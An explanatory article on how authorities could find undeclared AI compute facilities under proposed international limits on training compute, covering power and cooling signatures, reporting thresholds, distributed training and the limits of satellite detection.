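# Finding undeclared AI compute facilities, and why it gets harder as the size threshold falls

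## What is an undeclared AI compute facility, and why would anyone look for one?

An AI compute facility is a site that houses the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The large ones are data centers, buildings filled mostly with computers and the equipment that powers and cools them, but a small one can fit in a shipping container or a locked room in a factory. Several groups have proposed laws or international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model. Under such a scheme, the owner of a large enough facility would have to declare it to an authority. An undeclared facility is one that is large enough to require declaration but that its owner has not declared.

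An authority can enforce a limit on computing only against people whose computers it knows about. If nobody can find hidden facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU*, the authority monitors "only the compute that actors choose to show". Rival states also have little reason to agree to a limit they cannot check, because a government that holds back its own AI industry while a competitor carries on in secret falls behind. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but neither dares to try it. They also describe how, toward the end of the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of possible deals and helped bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

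### What is inside

The computing happens on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, and one of them, the H100, has become the field's standard for comparison. Accelerators are installed in servers such as Nvidia's DGX H100, which holds eight H100s along with ordinary processors, memory, fans and power converters.

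A fast network connects the servers. In conventional training, all the machines work on a single version of the model. After each batch of data, they calculate how the model should change, exchange the results and update together. Developers prefer to put everything in one building because of this constant exchange (Parshall 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). In distributed training, each of several sites keeps its own copy of the model, works alone for a while and then sends its updates to the others. This requires less frequent communication between sites but some extra computation.

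The rest of the building is electrical gear and cooling. Almost all the electricity that enters a compute facility becomes heat, because the chips do no mechanical work, store no energy, and send out a negligible amount of energy with the data. The cooling plant has to move that heat outdoors for as long as the chips run, so a site that draws 10 megawatts must shed about 10 megawatts of heat. This gives an outside observer two possible signatures (features that suggest a compute facility): a large, steady electrical load and the equipment that gets rid of the heat.

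Parshall estimates a facility's power draw starting from a single chip. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts. A server with eight of them is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, but heavy jobs draw roughly 80% of that, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. Cooling adds another 30 to 110%. Parshall assumes 60%, so two such servers, with 16 chips in total, draw about 26 kilowatts at the electricity meter, as much as some 20 American households. A facility with 20,000 H100s would draw 32 megawatts and need at least 4,000 square metres for the computers, plus 1,000 or more for the cooling.

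### Measuring size

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP used to train the model. In 2024 the largest runs took about 10^25 FLOP, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

Speed is a separate quantity, counted in FLOP per second. An H100 manages about 10^15 of them (989 trillion, to be exact) at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI work. One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is that much speed from whatever chips happen to supply it. The size of a run then follows from

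total FLOP = number of H100e × 10^15 × seconds of running × share of rated speed achieved.

A thousand H100e running for 100 days at full rated speed would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Real runs reach perhaps half the rated speed, often less, so the total would be proportionally lower.

A facility's electrical size is measured in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is a million watts, roughly the average use of 800 American households. Conversions between megawatts and H100e vary because authors count different things. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kilowatt per H100e, so 10,000 H100e correspond to 10 MW. Parshall includes cooling and estimates about 16 MW for the same facility. Newer chips need less power per H100e, because H100e measures only computing speed and later designs compute faster for each watt. A single air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips supplies about 18 H100e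 and, by Parshall's estimate, draws around 18 kilowatts with cooling included, or about 1 kilowatt per H100e. An inspector who knows that a building is full of AI chips, but knows only its power draw, can therefore be wrong about its computing power by a factor of about two.

Proposals for regulation include rules based on total FLOP and rules based on speed. A training limit is the total FLOP that an agreement allows for training one model. A reporting threshold is the amount of computing power in one place above which the owner must declare it. A training run can't be seen in photographs, so searchers have to look for facilities, and the reporting threshold determines the smallest facility they must be able to find. The training limit alone doesn't determine this, because half as many chips can reach the same total in twice the time. Among the main proposals, the lowest reporting threshold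 is 16 H100e, or two servers.

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares ten data centers. Inspectors can visit them, attach instruments and interview the staff to find out whether the chips are doing what the owners claim. Parshall calls this correctness. But inspectors can't learn from these visits whether there is an eleventh data center. That is a matter of completeness, which means accounting for every chip that could train a model.

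Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, draw the division more finely. They started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programmes, and arrived at four subgoals:

- **1A.** The declared uses of the chips took place as described.
- **1B.** Those uses obey the rules. A model has passed the safety tests an agreement demands, for instance.
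- **2A.** The declared sites did no other large job on the side. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.
- **2B.** No large undeclared sites exist. Their name for this is data center detection.

The search for undeclared facilities is subgoal 2B. The two papers define a complete declaration differently. For Baker and colleagues, it omits neither sites nor uses, so it also covers 2A, while Parshall uses "completeness" only for the chips themselves. The narrower sense is more useful here. Subgoal 2B also includes a case that is easy to overlook, an undeclared cluster (a set of connected chips) inside a known data center. A violator could put the cluster in its own building or hide it among the declared machines at a known site. Finding a cluster hidden at a known site is largely a job for whoever already inspects that site.

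Doing well on one of the four subgoals does not make up for doing badly on another, because a violator who wants to avoid detection will choose the route where it is least likely. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance of catching it on that route. Excellent instruments in declared data centers add little if an undeclared data center would go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which someone combines a small violation at a declared site with another small one elsewhere. They propose a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each subgoal.

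2B is difficult because inspectors must show that an entire country has no hidden facility. A search that finds nothing may have missed one, so how reassuring the result is depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an inspectorate thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has one hidden facility. If it runs a search that would find such a facility half the time and finds nothing, the chance that one exists drops only to about 11%. If the search would succeed nine times in ten, the chance drops to about 2%. Baker and colleagues accept that certainty is unattainable and mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might consider sufficient.

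They also keep the task fairly manageable by limiting their analysis to computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months, partly because anything much smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computer owners. Other authors have since asked what happens below that scale. Koopmanschap and Barten split the control of AI chips into three problems: monitoring chips already under supervision, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and detecting hidden capacity. They conclude that detection breaks down first as the threshold falls, and add that existing proposals focus more on supervising known chips than on the other two problems.

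### Who would search, and with what access

Much of the disagreement about whether hidden facilities can be found is about who is looking. A national regulator searching its own territory can compel people to hand over evidence. It can ask utilities for customers' electricity records, read building permits and obtain warrants. In a study of the United States, Parshall notes that constitutional protection against searches is weaker for commercial customers than for homes, and that administrative warrants are an option.

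An international inspectorate has only the rights that a treaty gives it. The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies are the usual models. The IAEA uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan its visits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another can call for a challenge inspection at short notice. If a state refuses to admit the inspectors, the refusal is a warning sign, but other states still don't know what is in the building.

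A rival state acting alone can monitor others only through national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own remote monitoring methods, chiefly satellites, that don't need the other side's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues also include whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence, because none of these needs the suspected state's approval. Harack and colleagues consider such unilateral methods of limited use for learning what computations another state is running, but more useful for seeing the broad shape of its activity, such as its investment in computing and power supply. That makes them better suited to checking whether a state's declaration is complete than whether it is correct.

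| Method | Regulator at home | International inspectorate | Rival state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes | If the host state allows overflight | Only covertly |
| Electricity records | By law or warrant | If the treaty grants access | Only by espionage |
| Visits to a suspect building | With a warrant | If the treaty provides for them | No |
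| Reports from insiders | Yes | If staff can reach inspectors safely | Through intelligence work |

Access to electricity records depends on who is searching. A home regulator can get them through a routine administrative request. Koopmanschap and Barten accordingly list power monitoring as a method that needs the utility's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues place it among the national technical means, but the passive version they describe relies on grid data stolen by spies. Both classifications are defensible, but they lead to very different expectations of what a foreign government could learn.

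Who is hiding a facility depends on who is looking for it. When a government searches its own territory, the suspect is usually a company or other private group, and the government can use its own records as evidence. Parshall considers such a case, in which a well-funded private actor spreads a training run over many small sites on the American grid. In a dispute between governments, the suspect may be the state itself, which owns or controls the records, can alter them and can turn visitors away. A method that helps an American regulator find an American company's facility is therefore of little use to China in checking on the US government, or to the United States in checking on China's. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check that each was enforcing the rules properly at home.

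### Where the politics stand

No international agreement in force requires such a search. The most developed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs, supervise mid-sized ones and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. To find existing chips, intelligence agencies and police forces would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, challenge inspections and tips from insiders. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this is missing, and that the agreement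 would give up some of the benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaks of sensitive information.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails, including independent checks on developers (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Neither announcement contains a cap on computing power or a plan to look for hidden sites. Guterres had come closer to the subject in September, when he warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for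 AI*, 2026).

The draft has no coalition without the United States, but in the same month President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. An agreement Trump brokered with AI executives that September relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

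## How big is the facility that a given limit requires inspectors to find?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found numerical limits in only four. The others concentrate on methods of verification and do not set a limit. Across the four that do, the facility that inspectors would have to find ranges from two servers in a cupboard to a complex that draws as much power as 80,000 American homes.

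### From operations to buildings

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the lowest reporting threshold. It requires any group of AI chips above 16 H100e to be in a declared, monitored facility. *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, requires a licence above 10^17 FLOP per second. One H100 performs roughly 10^15, so this is about 100 H100e. The *Appendixes* to Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building superhuman general AI, set a threshold of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100e.

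Aguirre's threshold is strictly a hardware rule, under which any larger cluster with fast internal links would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Inspectors can still treat it as a reporting threshold, because every cluster above it has to be supervised. The fourth proposal with figures, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), caps training at 10^25 FLOP but sets no threshold for clusters, so it doesn't specify how small a facility inspectors would have to look for.

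Two of the plans also cap computing speed. Miotti and colleagues prohibit anything above 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre would let no model run at more than 10^20. A US executive order of October 2023 used the same 10^20 threshold, requiring cloud computing companies to report faster clusters if those clusters also had very fast networking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A later order revoked it in January 2025.

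| Computing power | Rule that applies above this size | Training limit in the same plan | Power, computers only / with cooling | Floor space for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e (2 servers) | Scher and colleagues: declare and monitor | 10^24 FLOP | 16 / 26 kW | 3 m² |
| 100 H100e (13 servers) | Miotti and colleagues: licence | 10^27 FLOP | 100 / 160 kW | 20 m² |
| 1,000 H100e (125 servers) | Aguirre: remote permission | 10^27 FLOP | 1 / 1.6 MW | 200 m² |
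| 10,000 H100e (1,250 servers) | Miotti and colleagues: prohibited | 10^27 FLOP | 10 / 16 MW | 2,000 m² |
| 100,000 H100e (12,500 servers) | Aguirre: too fast for running any model; US order of 2023: report | 10^27 FLOP; no limit in the US order | 100 / 160 MW | 20,000 m² |

The floor space is a rough minimum. Koopmanschap and Barten give 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100e, or 0.2 square metres per chip, which agrees with Parshall's estimate. The other rows scale that figure. Cooling equipment adds a quarter or more to the floor space. At 100 H100e, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

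The threshold also determines who could afford to break the rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, who chose sixteen partly because few individuals own that many. At the same price per chip, 1,000 would cost about $31 million and 10,000 about $310 million.

An agreement could start with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could declare and centralise all sites above 100,000 H100e within ten days, those above 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later, as intelligence services improve their search methods. They acknowledge that a staged schedule gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

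### Why published power figures differ

The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1 kilowatt per H100 for the computers alone and Parshall's 1.6 kilowatts with cooling. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts each, which is close to the manufacturer's rating for a whole server divided by its eight chips. Cooling needs vary so much between buildings that the total per H100 could be from 1.3 to 2.1 kilowatts.

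A detection limit in megawatts is ambiguous unless it specifies which power use it counts. A 10 MW facility holds about 10,000 H100s if the 10 MW covers only the computers, but about 6,300 if it is the electricity meter reading.

### How long a violator can wait

A training limit implies a size only once someone has decided how long the run may last. Parshall works through the case of 10^27 FLOP, the limit that Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues both propose. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, a coarser number format that doubles its 16-bit speed. Parshall assumes that the run achieves 40% of this and lasts 740 days, or about 6.39 × 10^7 seconds:

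10^27 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 6.39 × 10^7) ≈ 19,800 chips

A developer who trained at 16-bit precision would need twice as many chips, about 39,500, and some 63 MW instead of 32.

The 740 days come from a formula that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, published in 2022. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a very long run can finish behind a rival's run that started later on better equipment. The longest run worth starting, in years, is

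T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of computing power per dollar, of algorithmic efficiency and of spending. An agreement that restricted research as well as training would slow all three. For that case Parshall takes growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives a sum of about 0.49 and a run of two years. At the rates Parshall gives for today, the longest sensible run is four and a half months, and 10^27 FLOP would take about 107,000 H100s. An agreement that slows AI progress therefore lets a violator use a smaller facility, because there is less to lose by waiting.

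Scher and colleagues also considered training time when they chose a threshold of 16 H100e. They assume 8-bit precision and half the rated speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic". Two servers with 16 H100s in total would then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where their draft agreement begins to monitor training, and two years to reach 10^24, where it prohibits training. But the draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, and the same servers would reach that in about 73 days. The threshold therefore makes it slow to train a prohibited new model on undeclared chips, but gives much less protection against substantial changes to an old one.

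The other plans set thresholds much further below the size of a site that could break the training limit by itself. On Parshall's assumptions, a cluster just under Miotti and colleagues' threshold would need 400 years to perform 10^27 FLOP, and one just under Aguirre's would need 40. If nobody would wait longer than two years, a single site would have to be about 200 times Miotti and colleagues' threshold, or 20 times Aguirre's, to break the limit. Inspectors could therefore miss many sites near either threshold without missing one that could break the limit by itself.

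All of this concerns training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a single cluster of only a few chips. If copies of a dangerous model were already circulating, inspectors would need to look for the smallest facilities in the range, whatever the training limit.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of ability was falling by a factor of about three each year. Scher and Thiergart illustrate that at this rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

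Several newer estimates are higher. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gave a best guess of about tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks at models that matched earlier ones with less training. The median reduction was also around tenfold a year, but individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, published the highest headline figure, sixtyfold, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a range of two to six times, from a 2024 study.

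Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure measures how quickly the smallest amount of training anyone has needed to match an existing model's ability falls. That is the relevant rate if inspectors want to keep a known capability out of hidden facilities. Latecomers have an advantage on this measure because they can train on better data, some of it written by stronger models. Ho thinks better data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. Ho also reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers had estimated.

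*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that the most important algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Over about a decade, the gain might be only 20-fold for a run of 10^16 FLOP, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. But the small clusters that inspectors would need to find could still gain a lot, because they can do much larger runs than that. One H100 can perform 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds, and sixteen running for two years can perform about 10^24, where the same analysis implies very large gains. Those gains are uncertain because, as Ho notes, the paper extrapolates them from experiments no larger than 10^18 FLOP.

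How long a threshold stays useful depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Suppose that reaching the ability a limit should prevent takes 10^27 FLOP today. The 200-fold margin in Miotti and colleagues' plan would then disappear in just under five years at threefold progress a year, or a little over two years at tenfold. Aguirre's 20-fold margin would last less than three years at the slower rate and about 16 months at the faster one. If research were restricted and progress fell to 50% a year, as Parshall assumes, the two margins would last about 13 and 7 years.

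In response, the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body lower the training limits and the permitted cluster size immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100e as a possible next step. Barnett thinks some restriction on research would probably be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. If progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett expects limits based on computing power would stop working altogether.

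### More efficient chips

Computing per watt in new chips grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. A search method that reliably found any facility whose computers draw more than 10 MW might today miss a site with just under 10,000 H100e. After three years of improvement at that rate, it could miss one with 41,000.

According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile updated in September 2026, a Google data center in Nebraska now has an estimated 199,000 H100e and uses 237 MW for its computers, or 1.19 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts per H100e. Computing power would grow to about four and a half times its current level, while electricity use would rise by two thirds.

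The contrast is sharper between individual buildings, because Epoch AI assigns each of them the same 79 MW:

| Building | Start of operation | H100e | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 1.98 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.65 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 0.71 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 0.20 |

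Building 5 would have ten times the computing power of Building 1 on the same electricity. That is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, close to Scher and Thiergart's figure. The last two rows are forecasts for buildings whose sites were still empty, cleared land in May 2026. If the forecasts hold, 10 MW of computers would provide about 51,000 H100e at Building 5's efficiency, compared with 5,000 at Building 1's.

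With a fixed limit of detection in megawatts, the sites that inspectors miss can therefore hold more computing power each year. If a reporting threshold is fixed in H100e instead, the smallest facility that inspectors must find draws less power each year. The computers in a site of 1,000 H100e draw about 1 MW if they are H100s. At Building 5's efficiency they would draw 200 kW, only twice as much as the computers in a container of 100 H100s draw today. Small hidden sites may not reach that efficiency, however. Parshall notes that the most efficient designs need liquid cooling, which requires specialised equipment instead of ordinary air conditioning.

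### Training across several sites

So far the calculations have assumed that a training run takes place in one building. Scher and Thiergart consider a run that needs 100,000 H100s. If all the chips must be in one place, inspectors need only look for sites of that size, which they could probably detect. If distributed training works well enough, the same run could be split across 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Inspectors would then have to find facilities a twentieth of the size, each drawing only about 6 MW.

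Splitting a training run across sites raises its cost, but Scher and Thiergart argue that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford a 30% increase. Google has already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, although it connected them with its own fast network. Rahman (2026) finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that advances in distributed training can weaken limits that depend on the size of individual clusters.

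With distributed training, the training limit no longer determines the size of the building that inspectors must find. A limit of 10^27 FLOP implied a site of about 20,000 H100s for a run in one place, but a distributed run could use much smaller sites. An authority therefore has to set a reporting threshold low enough to make splitting impractical, and define what counts as a single cluster. Scher and colleagues count chips together if they are in the same place, if their owner has networked them to work on the same job, or if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. They also limit the whole group's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, because the memory at each site restricts the size of the model it can train.

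Under that definition, the 20 linked sites in Scher and Thiergart's example would legally be one large cluster. But the definition helps only after someone has found the sites and shown that they work together. Barnett writes that if distributed training improves further, governments could tighten the memory limit, lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers or assign the search to intelligence agencies. Lowering the cluster size would bring more ordinary computer owners under supervision, and capable adversaries might disguise their traffic. Splitting a cluster does cost the violator money, and every extra site gives inspectors another chance to find one.

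Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest that training over slow connections could spread to consumer graphics cards, which they leave out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or state intelligence would probably notice an attempt to gather large numbers of these cards, but warn that preventing this could seriously intrude on privacy.

### The advantage of having the most chips

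Better algorithms and chips also help the owners of large facilities, which Scher and Thiergart call the "performance effect". An improvement that lets a small cluster match last year's best model also lets a large one train a better model. If the improvement is available to everyone, whoever has the most computing power may still have the most capable models. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government that mainly fears falling behind could therefore concentrate on its rivals' largest sites and worry less about a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips.

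This offers little reassurance if the danger lies in a particular ability. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon remains dangerous after someone else has trained a better one. A cap on training also weakens the performance effect, because it stops the owners of declared facilities from using their advantage. Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP, a secret run of 10^25 FLOP would be ten times the size of the largest new run ordinarily allowed, though smaller than some runs from before the agreement.

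Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might need to watch only the 50 largest data centers in the world if all these factors developed favourably. They think it more likely that inspectors will have to monitor much more computing power over time.

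## What can satellites and aircraft recognise, and at what size do they fail?

Satellite images show roofs, yards and the equipment on them, but not chips, so analysts have to infer what is inside a building from its exterior. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group compiles its public catalogue of large AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. Cooling units, on the roof or around the building, look like boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, sit in rows along the walls. A substation, which takes in high-voltage power from the grid, looks in the United States like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it.

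Cooling is the most useful of these in a search because the amount of cooling equipment depends on how much heat the chips give off. Scher and Thiergart think cooling may be the key difference between data centers and other industrial buildings, but they doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. A satellite search therefore produces a list of probable data centers, and somebody still has to find out which contain AI chips.

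### From cooling towers to ordinary air conditioning

Koopmanschap and Barten describe what stands outside a facility at 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e. At 10,000 H100e, the chips give off about 10 MW of heat, and a large water-cooled chiller plant or an array of cooling towers usually removes it. The towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, stand in tall rows on the ground and look different from the smaller units on some commercial roofs. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW.

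The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, so its cooling plant must remove 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre of floor. In a US government survey, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a cooling-tower array beside a 2,000-square-metre building is an anomaly. It would not be one if the owner installed the same chips in part of a much larger building, where cooling towers are common.

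Manufacturers' standard designs for 1,000 H100e, or about 1 MW, use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long horizontal boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same machines. Central chillers serve 3% of US commercial buildings and 19% of commercial floor space, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a chiller plant on a small or mid-size building unremarkable.

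The survey shares don't fully support that contrast. Only 3% of smaller buildings have cooling towers, and only 3% of all buildings have central chillers, yet Koopmanschap and Barten call the first anomalous and the second unremarkable. Their better argument is that hardly any ordinary building of 2,000 square metres needs 10 MW of cooling, while plenty of hospitals need 1 MW. But 1,000 H100e fit into about 200 square metres, and a 1 MW chiller plant would be just as oversized for a building that small. An analyst who compared cooling capacity with floor area, instead of looking for one type of machine, might pick out some 1 MW sites, though an owner could prevent this by renting a building the size of a small hospital.

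Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive external feature on a facility of 100 H100e, which fits in a 12-metre container. The container needs only ordinary air conditioning. Vertiv's SmartMod, a commercial product of this size, has two to six cooling units inside and condensers outside that look like those of any commercial air conditioner. Packaged air conditioning of this kind serves 43% of US commercial buildings and 58% of commercial floor space.

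Satellites and aircraft cannot recognise a site as small as 16 H100e. Its two servers would leave no outside trace except some extra air conditioning. Parshall thinks a private house with two such servers would probably need a second air-conditioning unit, which would have to run all year. A neighbour might find it odd that the unit runs in winter, but a single photograph from above would show only an air conditioner.

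Sharper images would not solve this. In a commercial satellite image with 50-centimetre pixels, a shipping container is about 24 pixels long and 5 wide. An analyst can easily see the container, and probably the condensers beside it, but has no reason to pick it out from the country's other containers and air conditioners.

### Clymer's classifier and the 10 MW limit

Satellites are most often said to reliably find facilities down to 10 MW. That figure comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every data center above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below. Those four were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

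Four misses are weak evidence of how well the classifier detects small sites in general. A classifier that could recognise half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the four misses rule out only detection rates above 53%. They show that the classifier did not dependably find small data centers, but one that found a third of them could easily have missed all four.

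The program's perfect score on sites above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many such sites there were. If there were ten, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Clymer would have needed at least 29 large sites without a miss to show, with the same confidence, that the program finds at least 90% of them.

The sample also doesn't show exactly where the program begins to fail. The largest site the program missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and the sample contained no sites between that and 10 MW, so the limit could be 4 MW or 9 MW. Cooling towers become economical at 5 to 10 MW, which is a separate reason to expect a change somewhere in this range, but it doesn't show how well anyone could recognise a 6 MW site in practice.

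Koopmanschap and Barten's account also omits the number of false positives, the ordinary buildings that the program wrongly labelled as data centers. In a search of a whole country, this number matters at least as much as the detection rate. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads for every million buildings it examined. The detection rate alone doesn't show that the program can tell data centers from other buildings, because a program that flagged every building would also find every data center above 10 MW.

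Researchers can measure a detection rate only on data centers that somebody has already located, and most of those belong to companies that made no effort to hide them. The detection rate in a real search for hidden facilities could be much lower.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis. They argue that one successful test shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that it is impossible below that size. More effort might reveal smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in public research. Parshall also writes that satellites readily detect facilities above about 10 MW, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten for this, so it is not an independent measurement.

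If the limit is roughly right, satellites can find the 32 MW facility that a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP would need. They can also find clusters at both proposed caps on computing speed, as long as the chips are about as efficient as H100s. But the highest proposed reporting threshold, 1,000 H100e, is a tenth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, and the lowest, 16 H100e, is about one six-hundredth.

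### How Epoch AI finds data centers

Epoch AI's catalogue is the best public evidence of what a patient search can achieve, and most of that search doesn't use satellite images. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news, social media, commercial databases and its own earlier list of AI clusters. It turns to satellite images once it knows roughly where to look. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers scanned images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

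The researchers found some sites by accident, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, where they were looking for one of Meta's buildings. If images don't settle the location, they use AI tools to search for documents such as building permits, which often give a precise address. Air pollution permits are especially helpful because American data centers normally need one for their diesel generators. The application lists the number and capacity of the generators, and their total capacity often matches the site's peak power use, although this has become less reliable at the largest sites.

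404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported in November 2025 that Epoch AI's catalogue covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch put the share at 46%, with a 90% chance that it lies between 30% and 79%. The range is wide because Epoch has to estimate the world total from its figures on chip sales. The catalogue now holds 96 data centers whose computers can draw a total of 15,100 MW, an average of about 157 MW each. The smallest are under 50 MW and the largest is just over 1,000 MW.

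The 46% is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and with some exceptions leaves out anything that opened before 2024. Much of the missing 54% could be in places where the group has not looked. But the sites it did find had usually left traces in newspapers and permit files, and an undeclared facility would leave fewer. Epoch AI expects that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. The supposed limit for satellites is 10 MW, so even a dedicated group working with public information has not yet searched systematically down to that limit.

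### Estimating power from fans

Once the researchers have found a site, they count its cooling units to estimate how much power its computers use. They identify the type of unit, count and measure its fans, and look up the likely cooling capacity in a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products. This takes images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Two formulas give the rest:

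power of the computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

power of the whole facility = power of the computers × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computers. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

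At one building in Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW. The two figures agree to within about 1%, but they measure how much heat the cooling towers can remove, and the computers may produce less.

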